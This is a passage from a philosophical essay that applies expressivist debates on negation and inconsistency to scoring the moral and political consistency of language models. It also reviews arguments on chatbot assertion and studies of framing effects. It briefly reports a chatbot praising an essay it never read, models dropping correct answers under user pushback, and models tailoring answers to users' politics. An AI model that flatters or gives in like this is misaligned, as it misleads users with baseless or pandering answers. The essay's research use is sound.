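Most expressivists deal with the negation problem by adding another attitude. On their view, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing and "stealing is not wrong" expresses tolerance of it. Abstention is then the absence of both attitudes, so all three outputs have different translations.

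Schroeder agrees that expressivists can do this. His objection is that they haven't explained why disapproval and tolerance are inconsistent, and he distinguishes two forms that such an inconsistency might take:

- **A-type inconsistency:** one kind of attitude held towards two incompatible contents, as with intending to go and intending not to go.
- **B-type inconsistency:** two different kinds of attitude that clash over one content, as with disapproving of stealing and tolerating it.

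A-type inconsistency arises only with some attitudes. Schroeder calls an attitude inconsistency-transmitting if holding it towards inconsistent contents is itself inconsistent. Belief is the standard example, and intention is probably another, but wondering is not. Once we know that an attitude has this feature, we can find inconsistencies by checking only the contents.

Disapproval and tolerance have the same content, so the content can't be the source of the clash. Schroeder compares expressivists who rely on tolerance to a woman who believes that permissibility and impermissibility are two separate properties, and who can't define either in terms of the other. She insists that nothing could have both, and says that by "not permissible" she just means "impermissible". She is right that nothing can have both, but the normal reason is that "impermissible" means "not permissible", and she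 has given up that definition.

The problem also arises for sentences joined by "and". Thinking that lying and stealing are both wrong is different from thinking that it is wrong to do both, so "lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" can't just express disapproval of doing both. Expressivists therefore need a new attitude for "and", another for the negation of that sentence, and so on without end. Horgan and Timmons accept this and postulate a distinct kind of attitude for each logical construction. Schroeder thinks their logic lists what expressivists have to explain without explaining any of it.

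### Being for

Schroeder finds his own solution by asking why ordinary descriptive words don't have this problem. The attitude expressed by "grass is green" has two parts, belief and the property of being green, and the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green" goes between them. If the sentence instead expressed a single, unanalysable attitude towards grass called believing-green, there would be no place for the "not". We would have to invent a second attitude, believing-not-green, and we couldn't explain why it clashes with the first.

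He proposes to divide disapproval in the same way. The general part is an attitude that he calls being for. It is positive, and people who are for doing something tend to do it, other things being equal. The specific part is a relation to the act, and he uses blaming as his example. To disapprove of stealing is then to be for blaming for stealing, which provides the missing place:

| About Jon | Translation |
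|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong | Jon is for blaming for stealing |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong | Jon is not for blaming for stealing |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong | Jon is for not blaming for stealing |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jon is for blaming for not stealing |

Calling stealing "wrong" now expresses being for blaming for stealing, and calling it "not wrong" expresses being for not blaming for stealing. The attitude is the same in both cases, but nobody can do both things. If being for is inconsistency-transmitting, holding it towards both is therefore an A-type inconsistency, like intending to go and intending not to go. Tolerance is now being for not blaming, so it is no longer a mysterious extra attitude.

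The same approach works for Geach's argument. Let L stand for blaming for lying, and G for blaming for getting your little brother to lie. Schroeder treats "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" as "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong". Someone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion is then for three things:

L

not L, or G

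not G

Nobody can do all three. Someone who blames people for lying can do the second only by also blaming people for getting their little brother to lie, and that rules out the third. So a scorer could count the answers "yes, yes, no" as a conflict of attitudes without assuming that any of them is true or false.

The solution depends on every moral sentence having this extra structure. *The Frege-Geach Objection to Expressivism* (Köhler 2012) discusses an objection from John Skorupski, who considers a sentence that expresses being for an act directly. If "one ought to give to charity" expressed only being for giving to charity, the negation problem would return, because "one ought not to give" would already express being for not giving. Köhler replies that Schroeder can deny that any declarative sentence works like this. Perhaps people express being for an act directly only with other kinds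 of sentence, such as imperatives. This seems plausible, since "give to charity" has an opposite, "don't give to charity", but no imperative means just that giving isn't required.

### What being for costs

Schroeder's solution assumes that being for is inconsistency-transmitting, and his only examples of such an attitude are belief and intention. Some philosophers think that it is inconsistent to intend incompatible things only because intending something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, the inconsistency comes from belief, and expressivists have no example of an attitude that transmits inconsistency independently of belief, as they need being for to do.

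Sentences that combine morality with ordinary facts raise a bigger problem. "Stealing is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent with "stealing is not wrong" and with "grass is not green". Schroeder explains inconsistency by finding one attitude with incompatible contents, so all three sentences have to express the same attitude. For an expressivist that attitude can't be belief, so it has to be "being for", and believing that grass is green has to be a way of being for something. This result is awkward for the many people who became expressivists because they thought that beliefs and motivating attitudes are fundamentally different.

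Mabrito (2009), in *Being For*, a review of Schroeder's book of the same name, describes a problem that arises when Schroeder analyses belief in this way. Schroeder first suggests that to believe that the sky is blue is to be for proceeding as if the sky is blue, which means treating this as settled when deciding what to do. By his rule for "not", "the sky is not blue" then expresses being for not proceeding as if the sky is blue. That isn't the belief that the sky is not blue, because a person with no idea what colour the sky is might also be for not proceeding as if it is blue. So a distinction much like that between abstention and denial causes trouble again, this time for ordinary factual sentences.

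Schroeder then develops a more complicated theory, in which sentences express pairs of states of "being for". It covers a language with both moral and descriptive words, but he doubts that it extends to everything people say in natural languages. He isn't an expressivist, and he regards these problems as evidence against expressivism.

### Are clashes between different attitudes so mysterious?

Baker and Woods think that expressivists don't have to pay these costs, because B-type inconsistency is neither rare nor obscure. They use the term more widely than Schroeder does, for any clash that isn't due to one kind of attitude having inconsistent contents. Besides preferences, they give these examples:

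- **Confidence.** Steve is certain that the United States had a first president. He highly doubts that it was George Washington, and also highly doubts that it was anyone else. Bob has attitudes towards the same three claims but is confident that it was Washington. The contents are the same, so what is wrong with Steve's state of mind has to lie in his levels of confidence.
- **Intention and belief.** A person intends to do two things that she believes she can't do together. Her intentions would be fine without the belief.
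- **Liking and disliking.** Someone likes a pair of shoes, all things considered, and also dislikes them, all things considered. Shoes are not the kind of thing that can be inconsistent with each other.
- **Approval and disapproval.** Joe approves of dancing and disapproves of it. If he disapproved of dancing and also of not dancing, he would only be mean-spirited.

On one account, a real clash between attitudes has two signs. The person who holds them is hard to make sense of, and each attitude prevents the other from serving its function. For example, intentions guide action and beliefs keep track of the world, so a person who intends to do what she believes is impossible can't use that intention and belief together.

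Both signs also apply to A-type inconsistencies. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is hard to understand, and one of the beliefs must misrepresent the weather. Baker and Woods therefore see no reason to accept unexplained A-type inconsistencies while rejecting unexplained B-type ones. Calling belief inconsistency-transmitting names the fact that beliefs with inconsistent contents clash, without explaining it. Schroeder himself has doubts about whether anyone has explained it satisfactorily.

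Mabrito makes a similar point by sketching an explanation that covers both types. Suppose attitudes have aims, and two attitudes are inconsistent when their aims can't both be achieved. Beliefs aim at truth, so believing something and believing its negation are inconsistent. Disapproving of stealing and tolerating it are inconsistent for the same reason if the aim of tolerance is that the aim of disapproval not be achieved. Mabrito doesn't endorse this account, and he admits that expressivists would still have to specify the aims.

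The examples are convincing evidence that different kinds of attitude can clash. Schroeder concedes a few such cases, including intending to do something while believing that one won't. But the examples don't settle whether disapproval clashes with tolerance, which is weaker than approval. A person can think that dancing isn't wrong without being in favour of it. Baker and Woods's approach probably extends to tolerance, though. If disapproving of an act means excluding it from one's options, and tolerating it means leaving it among them, a person can't do both and still have a usable set of options.

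The endless list of attitudes for complex sentences remains a problem. Baker and Woods agree that a theory can't have infinitely many unexplained clashes, and that expressivists need rules for building complex attitudes out of simple ones, but they don't supply those rules.

### When a clash is a contradiction

Another worry about B-type inconsistency is that it might make logical errors too easy to commit. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" expresses attitudes that clash, yet it isn't a contradiction, because both halves could be true. If expressivists explain contradiction by clashing attitudes, they seem unable to distinguish contradictions from sentences like this one.

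Baker and Woods reply that logic applies first to sentences, and to attitudes only through the sentences that express them. Two sentences are logically inconsistent if their logical structure alone, including words like "not", is enough to show that the attitudes they express must clash. We don't need to know what "wrong" expresses to see that "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" clash, but we do need to know what "believe" means to see the problem with the remark about rain. People who think that moral sentences state facts need a similar distinction, because "this is water" and "this is not H₂O" can't both be true, but we can't show that by logic alone.

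They also offer a test for clashes that aren't contradictions. If another person could affirm both halves without a clash, both could be true. Anyone else can say "it is raining, but Frank doesn't believe that it is". Suppose a model writes, in a single answer, "euthanasia is wrong, but I have no view about euthanasia". Someone else could affirm that euthanasia is wrong and that the model has no view about it. The answer is therefore not a contradiction, though it is peculiar and a scorer might reasonably flag it as an attitude conflict.

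### Inconsistent sentences without clashing attitudes

Even if disapproval and tolerance do clash, this may not be what makes "wrong" and "not wrong" inconsistent. For example, Anna believes that grass is green, and says so. Ben is showing a class what a bad argument looks like, and says, "If grass is green, cows eat it. Grass is not green. So cows don't eat it." He only supposes that grass is not green, without believing it. Anna could suppose the same thing without giving up her belief, so their states of mind don't clash. Yet the sentences "grass is green" and "grass is not green" are still inconsistent.

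The same thing happens with moral sentences. A philosophy student who says "murder is not wrong" to see what follows doesn't tolerate murder and isn't insincere, but the sentence is still inconsistent with "murder is wrong".

An expressivist might answer that "grass is not green" is inconsistent with "grass is green" because of the belief people typically use it to express. But the two sentences are inconsistent however people use them. The expressivist might instead say that two sentences are inconsistent if they can express states of mind that clash, but this makes too many sentences inconsistent. Someone can say "I believe that grass is green" to assert that grass is green, and the belief she expresses then clashes with the belief that grass is not green. But "I believe that grass is green" and "grass is not green" can both be true, if she is wrong about grass.

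The objection resembles Geach's, except that the moral sentence stands alone instead of following an "if". It is a serious problem for expressivism as a theory of what sentences mean. It doesn't show that attitudes never conflict, so a scorer can still look for conflicts, but can't identify them just by finding inconsistent sentences.

### What a scorer may flag

These positions lead to different scoring rules. Suppose a model gives two verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances. If disapproval is the only attitude available and is inconsistency-transmitting, a scorer may flag the model for condemning both the act and its omission, but has no grounds to flag it for calling the act both "wrong" and "not wrong".

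A scorer who accepts Schroeder's proposal writes each verdict as being for something, and flags the pair if nobody could do both things. A scorer who follows Baker and Woods needs a list of the attitudes that the verdicts express and of the pairs that clash, with a reason for each pair, such as that the two attitudes can't both do their jobs. The rules give these results:

| Two verdicts on one act | Disapproval only | Being for | Baker and Woods |
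|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong; not wrong | Can't flag | Flag | Flag |
| Wrong; not doing it is wrong | Flag | Don't flag | Don't flag |
| Not wrong; not doing it is not wrong | Don't flag | Don't flag | Don't flag |
| Wrong; no verdict | Don't flag | Don't flag | Don't flag |

The two attitudes in the second row are logically consistent, because a person can blame both people who steal and people who don't. For Baker and Woods, such a person is like Joe when he disapproves of both dancing and not dancing. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, doesn't allow an act to be both forbidden and required. A scorer who wants to flag this pair on the attitude reading therefore needs a further premise, such as that nobody should disapprove of every available option.

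The case of Anna and Ben adds a condition to all of these rules. Before comparing two verdicts as attitudes, the scorer has to check that the model gave both as its own. A model might call euthanasia "not wrong" when told to defend it in a debate, and "wrong" when asked for its own view. The two sentences are inconsistent, but the scorer should not count them as an attitude conflict.

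## Whether a language model's value output asserts or expresses anything

A scorer who checks that a model gave both verdicts as its own assumes that a model can do so. People give a verdict as their own by asserting something or expressing an attitude. Several philosophers argue that language models can't assert anything, and some of their arguments would also imply that models can't express attitudes.

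### A speaker nobody can sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models cannot assert. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker can assert only if some of its outputs have a descriptive function, which means that they are there to be true or informative.
2. A speaker can assert only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion, for example by no longer trusting it.
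3. A model trained only to predict text produces outputs that are there to be probable, so they have no descriptive function.
4. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but nobody can sanction the model.

The requirement about sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. As *Chatting with Bots* explains, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker is open to sanction only if people track its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do track how reliable and consistent chatbots are. Training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to this, because raters' views of its credibility shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think a model is worse off when people stop trusting it.

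Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its errors and it responds to their reports, but it still isn't asserting that the room is cold, and pressing the button doesn't punish it. They think the thermometer lacks interests. They don't offer a theory of interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, to have any.

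A consistency evaluation is much like the button. Researchers count a model's flips, and its developer may train it to flip less, but on this view that doesn't make the model an asserter. Models have improved a great deal since the journal accepted the paper in April 2024, but that alone doesn't refute the argument, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily have anything to lose.

### What value outputs are for

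The requirement of a descriptive function applies to the speaker, not to each output, so a model might meet it through its answers about capital cities and still assert nothing when it answers a question about euthanasia.

Training a model to give correct answers requires a way to check them. A rater can look up the capital of Spain, but there is no agreed list of answers about euthanasia, so the rater can only judge whether an answer seems good. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that human ratings reflect a mixture of qualities, and that raters often prefer answers that support a mistaken user. A model may therefore give a particular answer about euthanasia because raters found similar answers balanced or inoffensive, in which case the answer's function would be to be acceptable.

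A language model's value outputs may be more like a courtesy in a bank's letter than a statement of fact. The letter might state a customer's balance and add "we value your custom". The bank includes the balance because it is correct and the courtesy because customers like it. If the balance is wrong, the letter has failed, but the courtesy can still please the customer even if the bank doesn't care about them at all.

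A cognitivist could reply that raters approve of some moral answers because those answers are true. Training for approval would then also be training for moral truth, if there are moral truths, which error theorists deny, and if raters are reasonably good at recognizing them. Expressivists who think that moral sentences don't describe anything will deny that even people's moral remarks have a descriptive function. So whether a model's value outputs have a descriptive function depends partly on the dispute between cognitivists and expressivists.

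### The case for chatbot assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert. First, chatbots' outputs are often informative, which is partly why people keep using them. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with sentences, such as stating, asking, warning, quoting and pretending. For example, a false sentence in a chatbot's short story doesn't worry us the way it would in an answer to a factual question. Third, chatbots behave quite like people who assert things. They can usually defend a claim, explain it, avoid blatantly contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if shown that it is unsupported.

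These reasons don't all apply equally well to value outputs. The informativeness of chatbots is weak evidence here, for the reason just given. The point about different uses of sentences is stronger, since a model can describe what Kant would say and then give an overall verdict.

The behavioural evidence is mixed. Models readily give reasons for their moral verdicts, but research cited by Stone and Stojnić found that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them. A model that withdraws a verdict may therefore be giving in to the user instead of responding to a good objection. If asserters are expected not to contradict themselves, a consistency evaluation also partly tests whether a model behaves like an asserter. A large number of flips is some evidence that the model wasn't asserting either verdict, in which case the flips aren't contradictory assertions.

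Williams and Bayne find the objections to chatbot assertion weighty. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how the capacity to assert develops, rather than concluding that chatbots are full asserters. Tiehen (2026) rejects chatbot assertion outright in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. He argues that speech acts require intentions about other people's minds, which models can't form because they don't understand causal relations.

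### Assertion as cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what people in a conversation owe each other. He reserves "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge the way people do when they give someone their word. Such speech requires the ability to cooperate, and a cooperative speaker tries to get things right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect.

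When a joint activity depends on cooperation, people who receive discursive respect owe it in return, because otherwise they are taking advantage of the other person. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for its user, because otherwise the user would owe it respect in return, and concludes that it can't cooperate and therefore can't assert.

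We may not be able to infer what attitudes a chatbot has from what we owe it. Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because disrespect can't harm them, for instance by making them feel small. But it seems that a speaker that can't be harmed could still be disposed to get things right for the listener, and that disposition might be enough to pass on knowledge. He replies that anything that plays the same role as discursive respect must also create the obligation to return it. A critic could answer that a disposition can pass on knowledge without creating that obligation.

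Even if Almotahari is right, scorers may not need models to make assertions in his sense. He accepts that young children make assertions in the everyday sense, although some of them can't yet be cooperative speakers. A child who says the dog is outside and then says it isn't has still contradicted herself. His argument also leaves open whether models have beliefs. So it doesn't rule out contradictions between a model's outputs, or between beliefs it might have.

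### Expressing an attitude without having one

It is hard to see how anyone could express an attitude they don't have. But sentences also express attitudes, in Bar-On's other sense of "express", and people often use such sentences without having the attitude.

Suppose a guest hates the soup but tells the host that it is delicious. He isn't expressing enjoyment, since he has none, but his words keep their usual meaning, because otherwise they couldn't mislead the host. If he then tells another guest that the soup is disgusting, he has made two opposed remarks without having conflicting attitudes, since he dislikes the soup throughout.

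*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats our engagement with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, in which their outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction. Acting is similar. An actor who says "I despise you" on stage isn't being insincere, because the contempt belongs to the character, and he isn't inconsistent if he plays someone more forgiving the next night. On such a view, a scorer might find that the chatbot's character is inconsistent, as readers sometimes do with characters in novels, without learning anything about the model's own attitudes.

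People also speak for others. A union's spokeswoman who reads out "we deplore this decision" expresses the union's attitude even if she privately welcomes the decision. If she reads out the opposite the next day, the conflict is in the union's position, not hers. To apply this to a model, we must know whom it speaks for. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) regards the ethics of current systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, and sometimes their users'. But Stone and Stojnić point out that designers don't choose what a chatbot writes on a given occasion. A company might stand behind its model's refusal to help build a weapon without standing behind what the model says about euthanasia.

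If the model instead echoes its raters, its opposed verdicts might come from raters who disagree with each other, like the brother and sister who disagree about lying to their mother. A scorer would be wrong to treat the siblings' two opinions as one person's conflicting attitudes.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 case in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one essay "stunning" and "beautifully restrained", although it had not retrieved the text. People normally use such words to express their own taste. ChatGPT's praise had no basis, but the words kept their meaning, which is why Guinzburg's readers can object to the praise as flattery.

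An expressivist can describe moral sentences in the same way. A model's "stealing is wrong" could inherit its meaning from the English speakers who use it to express disapproval, even if the model disapproves of nothing. A scorer who adopts the attitude reading therefore has to choose between claiming that the sentence is suitable for expressing disapproval and claiming that the model disapproves of stealing.

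### Do the two views carry over to AI?

Lu asks whether cognitivism and non-cognitivism could describe a future AI that works out its own moral principles, intends to act on them, and revises them when it detects inconsistencies. Lu thinks current models do none of this, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting text.

According to Lu, an AI might reason about morality without beliefs in the human sense, which cognitivists appeal to, and without the emotions, attitudes or desires that non-cognitivists appeal to. Neither theory in its usual form would suit such an AI. Lu argues that classifying only the sentences, for example by calling "Genocide is wrong" an assertion or a command not to commit genocide, doesn't avoid the problem, because both theories rely on mental states to explain why a sentence is one or the other. Both theories would therefore need substantial revision.

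Lu's argument seems right about what goes on inside the AI, but less clearly right about its sentences. If an AI uses English, its moral words have a history of human use, and a theory that explains their meaning by what English speakers typically do with them doesn't need a separate explanation for each speaker. The argument is also about possible future systems, so it doesn't show that a current model's value outputs are neither assertions nor expressions of attitude.

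### When inconsistency rules out a value

It is still an open question whether a model's answers reflect values or beliefs. Moore and colleagues assume that having values requires consistency.

Suppose Tom says on Monday that he loves opera, on Tuesday that he can't stand it and on Wednesday that he doesn't mind it. He buys tickets and then throws them away, with no discernible pattern. To love opera is, at least in part, to be disposed to praise it, seek it out and regret missing it in a range of circumstances. Tom has no such disposition, so he doesn't love opera, and he doesn't hate it either. We therefore wouldn't normally say that he has conflicting attitudes towards it.

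If this is right, very inconsistent answers show that a model has no value on the matter, not that it has conflicting values, because a conflict requires two attitudes and each must be somewhat stable. The same applies to beliefs. A model that answers at random doesn't believe both that euthanasia is wrong and that it isn't.

A scorer can't determine which of these is true from the overall rate of disagreement. One model might always answer "wrong" to one wording of a question and "not wrong" to another, while a second model picks either answer at random for both wordings. Across the two wordings, the first model would disagree with itself every time and the second only about half the time. Yet there is more reason to attribute attitudes to the first model, because its answers form a pattern.

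This argument doesn't tell us how much consistency a model needs before we can credit it with values, and we credit people with values that they often fail to act on. A model may also have settled values on some topics, such as slavery, but not on others, such as euthanasia. Consistency isn't sufficient either, because a recorded announcement is perfectly consistent but doesn't value anything.

Lu's condition about revision suggests a different test. A speaker who notices that its principles conflict and resolves the conflict seems to have a better claim to having values than one whose answers merely happen to agree. Researchers could show a model two of its conflicting verdicts and see how it responds. But they would have to distinguish real revision from a habit of giving in when challenged. Lu also doesn't count a system as reflecting when outside feedback merely adjusts its outputs.

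### Emotional wording and moral ratings

If value outputs express attitudes, one might expect emotional language to influence them even when the facts of a case stay the same. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested this on seven models. They took 4,678 everyday situations on which moral opinion was divided and had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, the two versions of a situation about buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter began "Feeling joy" and "Feeling remorse". The models rated every version separately, from 1 for a clear moral violation to 7 for entirely acceptable or praiseworthy.

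They also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. The researchers counted a reversal when adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive; negative) |
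|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%; 19% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%; 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%; 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%; 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%; 16% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%; 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%; 3% |

The changes in rating are averages for the everyday situations, and the reversals are for the groups of claims. Saim and Jiang summarize the reversals as up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the models gave ratings, not yes-or-no verdicts, and the 20% is for one small model in the negative-emotion condition. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the smaller model had more reversals.

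Both expressivists and cognitivists can explain these results. If "acceptable" expresses something like approval, as an expressivist holds, a warm or angry tone might well change how much approval an answer conveys. A cognitivist can reply that the emotion in the prompts belongs to the narrator, not the model, and can be relevant information about the act. Some versions used the form "Out of [emotion]", which gives a motive, and cutting off a daughter's internet access out of anger may really be worse than doing it out of compassion. Remorse tended to raise the ratings although it is a negative emotion, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator recognizes a wrong.

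Another explanation doesn't require the model to have beliefs or attitudes. Saim and Jiang point out that models learn from text by people whose feelings influence their moral judgments. A model could learn that angry language tends to accompany condemnation, and reproduce the association without disapproving of anything. This would also fit the finding about size if smaller models rely more on such superficial cues, whereas it is harder to see why they would have more attitudes.

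The comparison with people further weakens the study as evidence for the attitude reading. Four annotators rated 100 of the everyday situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, and only one annotator followed the pattern typical of the models. If people's moral judgments express attitudes, as expressivists think, then sensitivity to a narrator's emotion isn't a reliable sign that a judgment expresses an attitude. Four people are too few to settle this, though, and since each rated all three versions, they may have noticed that all three described the same act.

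### What a scorer may assume about the sentences

None of this shows that a model asserts its verdicts or has attitudes that they express, but a scorer may still be able to rely on what the sentences mean.

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if the speaker has certain communicative intentions, and chatbots lack those intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires those intentions.

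They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to her child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test on a patient, and can fairly say she followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never meant to give the nurse any. People also say words they didn't intend. Someone who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" has still said the word "bat".

These examples show that meaning can depart from a speaker's intentions, but not quite that there can be meaning without any intentions, since the doctor did intend to tell someone something. Stone and Stojnić therefore add a theory of what makes something a word. Waves that happen to trace "Spain" in the sand haven't produced a word, because nothing connects the marks to earlier uses of the word. A language model's output is connected to earlier uses through the text the model learned from and the patterns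 of use it picked up. This seems a good reason to give the model's sentences their ordinary meaning, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree.

If a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning, a scorer can report that the model produced two inconsistent sentences in answer to equivalent questions, without settling whether it asserted them, believed them or had any attitude behind them. Someone who thinks the outputs have no meaning can still accept the weaker claim that the two sentences would be inconsistent if a person used them in the ordinary way.

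## Answers that change with the wording of the question

A scorer has to show that two questions are equivalent before calling the answers inconsistent, because questions about the same policy can differ in meaning.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write the paraphrases for their study, then read all the English ones themselves. One question asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and its paraphrase asked whether offering one is "the government's responsibility". They removed this paraphrase because it subtly changed the meaning. Someone who thinks the government should offer citizenship because it would be humane, but doesn't think it has a duty to, could answer yes and then no without contradicting herself.

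### What makes two questions the same

On the assertion reading, two yes-or-no questions are the same if answering "yes" to either one asserts the same proposition. A useful test, which philosophers often trace to Frege, is whether someone who fully understood both questions could sensibly say yes to one and no to the other. If they could, a scorer can't treat different answers as a contradiction.

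Two questions can have correct answers that always match without being paraphrases. If utilitarianism is true, "Is this lie wrong?" and "Would this lie reduce overall well-being?" have closely connected answers, but someone who is undecided about utilitarianism can answer them differently without being confused. Moore and colleagues told GPT-4 that if the answer to the original question was "yes", the answer to the rephrased one should be "yes" too. That is a sensible instruction for writing paraphrases, but a scorer can't define paraphrases as questions that get the same answer. Inconsistency would then be impossible, because any two questions that got different answers would no longer count as paraphrases.

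Some of the paraphrases they kept differ about as much as the one they removed. In a set about censorship for national security, one version asks whether it is "permissible" for governments to censor, and another whether governments should be allowed to. A person might think such censorship is always wrong but that courts shouldn't have the power to stop it. In a set about businesses that refuse to serve LGBTQ+ people for religious reasons, one version asks whether businesses "can" do this, which might be a question about current law. Another asks whether they should have the right to, and a third asks whether it is appropriate. Anyone who thinks people have a right to do some things they shouldn't do could answer the last two differently.

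The set about businesses comes from one of the topics on which answers varied least between paraphrases. That consistency may not be a strength, since a model that didn't distinguish having a right to do something from being right to do it would also score well.

The researchers removed only three of 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics. For the German, Chinese and Japanese questions, annotators judged whether all the paraphrases of a question had the same meaning, and they said yes for 69% of the 562 sets. This is clearly better than chance but leaves nearly a third of the sets in doubt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a whole set fails if a single paraphrase differs.

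The attitude reading needs a different test, because people's attitudes to a thing depend partly on its description. Suppose a voter supports "the estate tax" and opposes "the death tax", which are two names for the same tax on what people leave when they die. He may not know they are the same. If he does, perhaps the first name makes him think of large fortunes and the second of grieving families. He is then for the tax in one respect and against it in another, which is ambivalence. His attitudes conflict only if, all things considered, he is both for and against the tax.

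On the attitude reading, two questions are the same if they invite the same kind of attitude towards the same thing in the same respect. A rewording can fail this test without changing any facts. Someone who says that citizenship is the government's responsibility is, roughly, ready to blame the government for not offering it, whereas someone who says that the government should offer it may only favour the policy.

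### Loaded names for one policy

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied how politically loaded terms affect models' answers. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics, including gun control and abortion, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The questions came in pairs that differed only in their terms. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The models answered each question five times on a five-point scale and five times in free text.

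On average, every model's answers moved towards the political side that favours the term. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models.

These averages combine very different rates. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the free-text figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

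Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe the substantive question as fixed but acknowledge that the two terms aren't necessarily equivalent. "Illegal" implies that people broke the law, while "undocumented" implies only that they lack papers. On the assertion reading, this difference could affect which policy is fair, so a reversal isn't automatically a contradiction. An expressivist might add that a loaded term also expresses an attitude, and that anyone who answers in the question's terms partly accepts that attitude.

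Another explanation is that a loaded term is evidence of the asker's politics, and models adapt their answers to the asker. In a separate test, the researchers kept the question identical and added a short biography of the user. Answers to users described as liberal and users described as conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Because the question stayed the same, a change in the proposition can't explain the difference. This doesn't prove that loaded terms work the same way, but it makes the explanation more plausible.

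### The 2024 study as a baseline

Moore and colleagues built a dataset of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting each paraphrase and translation separately. Before translation, it had 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or about 760 distinct questions with five wordings each. The researchers tested GPT-4o and open models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. They also gave some of the English questions to 165 people, of whom 81 answered paraphrases and 84 answered different questions on one topic.

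Moore and colleagues found that language models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, whereas earlier researchers had reported that language models were too inconsistent to have values. The models Moore and colleagues tested are now old, but the study is still useful because it compares models with people.

That comparison favours the models somewhat. People could answer only yes or no, so any change counted as a complete flip, whereas a model's probabilities could shift slightly. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. On their scale, where 0 is perfect consistency, the average across topics was .29 for people and .19 for Llama 3.

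In their best-known contrast, Llama 3 scored about .4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The human participants showed a similar pattern. One might conclude that the model has settled values about women's rights and conflicting ones about euthanasia.

But these scores compare answers to different questions on one topic, not to paraphrases of one question. Two of the five euthanasia questions call for predictions: whether people could misuse legal euthanasia, and whether legalizing it could lead to involuntary euthanasia. The other three are about its morality, its legality and the right to decide when and how one dies. Someone who wants euthanasia legalized with strict safeguards against misuse could answer yes to all five. She would appear deeply inconsistent, because a "yes" to either prediction presumably counts as opposition to euthanasia.

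The four questions on women's rights don't have this problem, because almost any supporter would say yes to all of them. They ask about equal pay, discrimination at work, reproductive health and whether sexual harassment needs more attention. The researchers had deleted a fifth question, which asked whether women's rights are adequately protected in the respondent's country. A supporter could easily have answered that one either way.

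A model that said yes to everything would therefore score 0 on women's rights and close to the maximum on euthanasia. The models did have a bias towards "yes". When the researchers looked only at questions where "yes" means support, overall consistency changed little, but that doesn't show that the contrast between these two topics would remain. The human pattern is also weak evidence, because each of the 84 people answered questions about one of 28 topics. If the researchers divided them evenly among the topics, only three people answered about euthanasia.

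### How far apart two answers are

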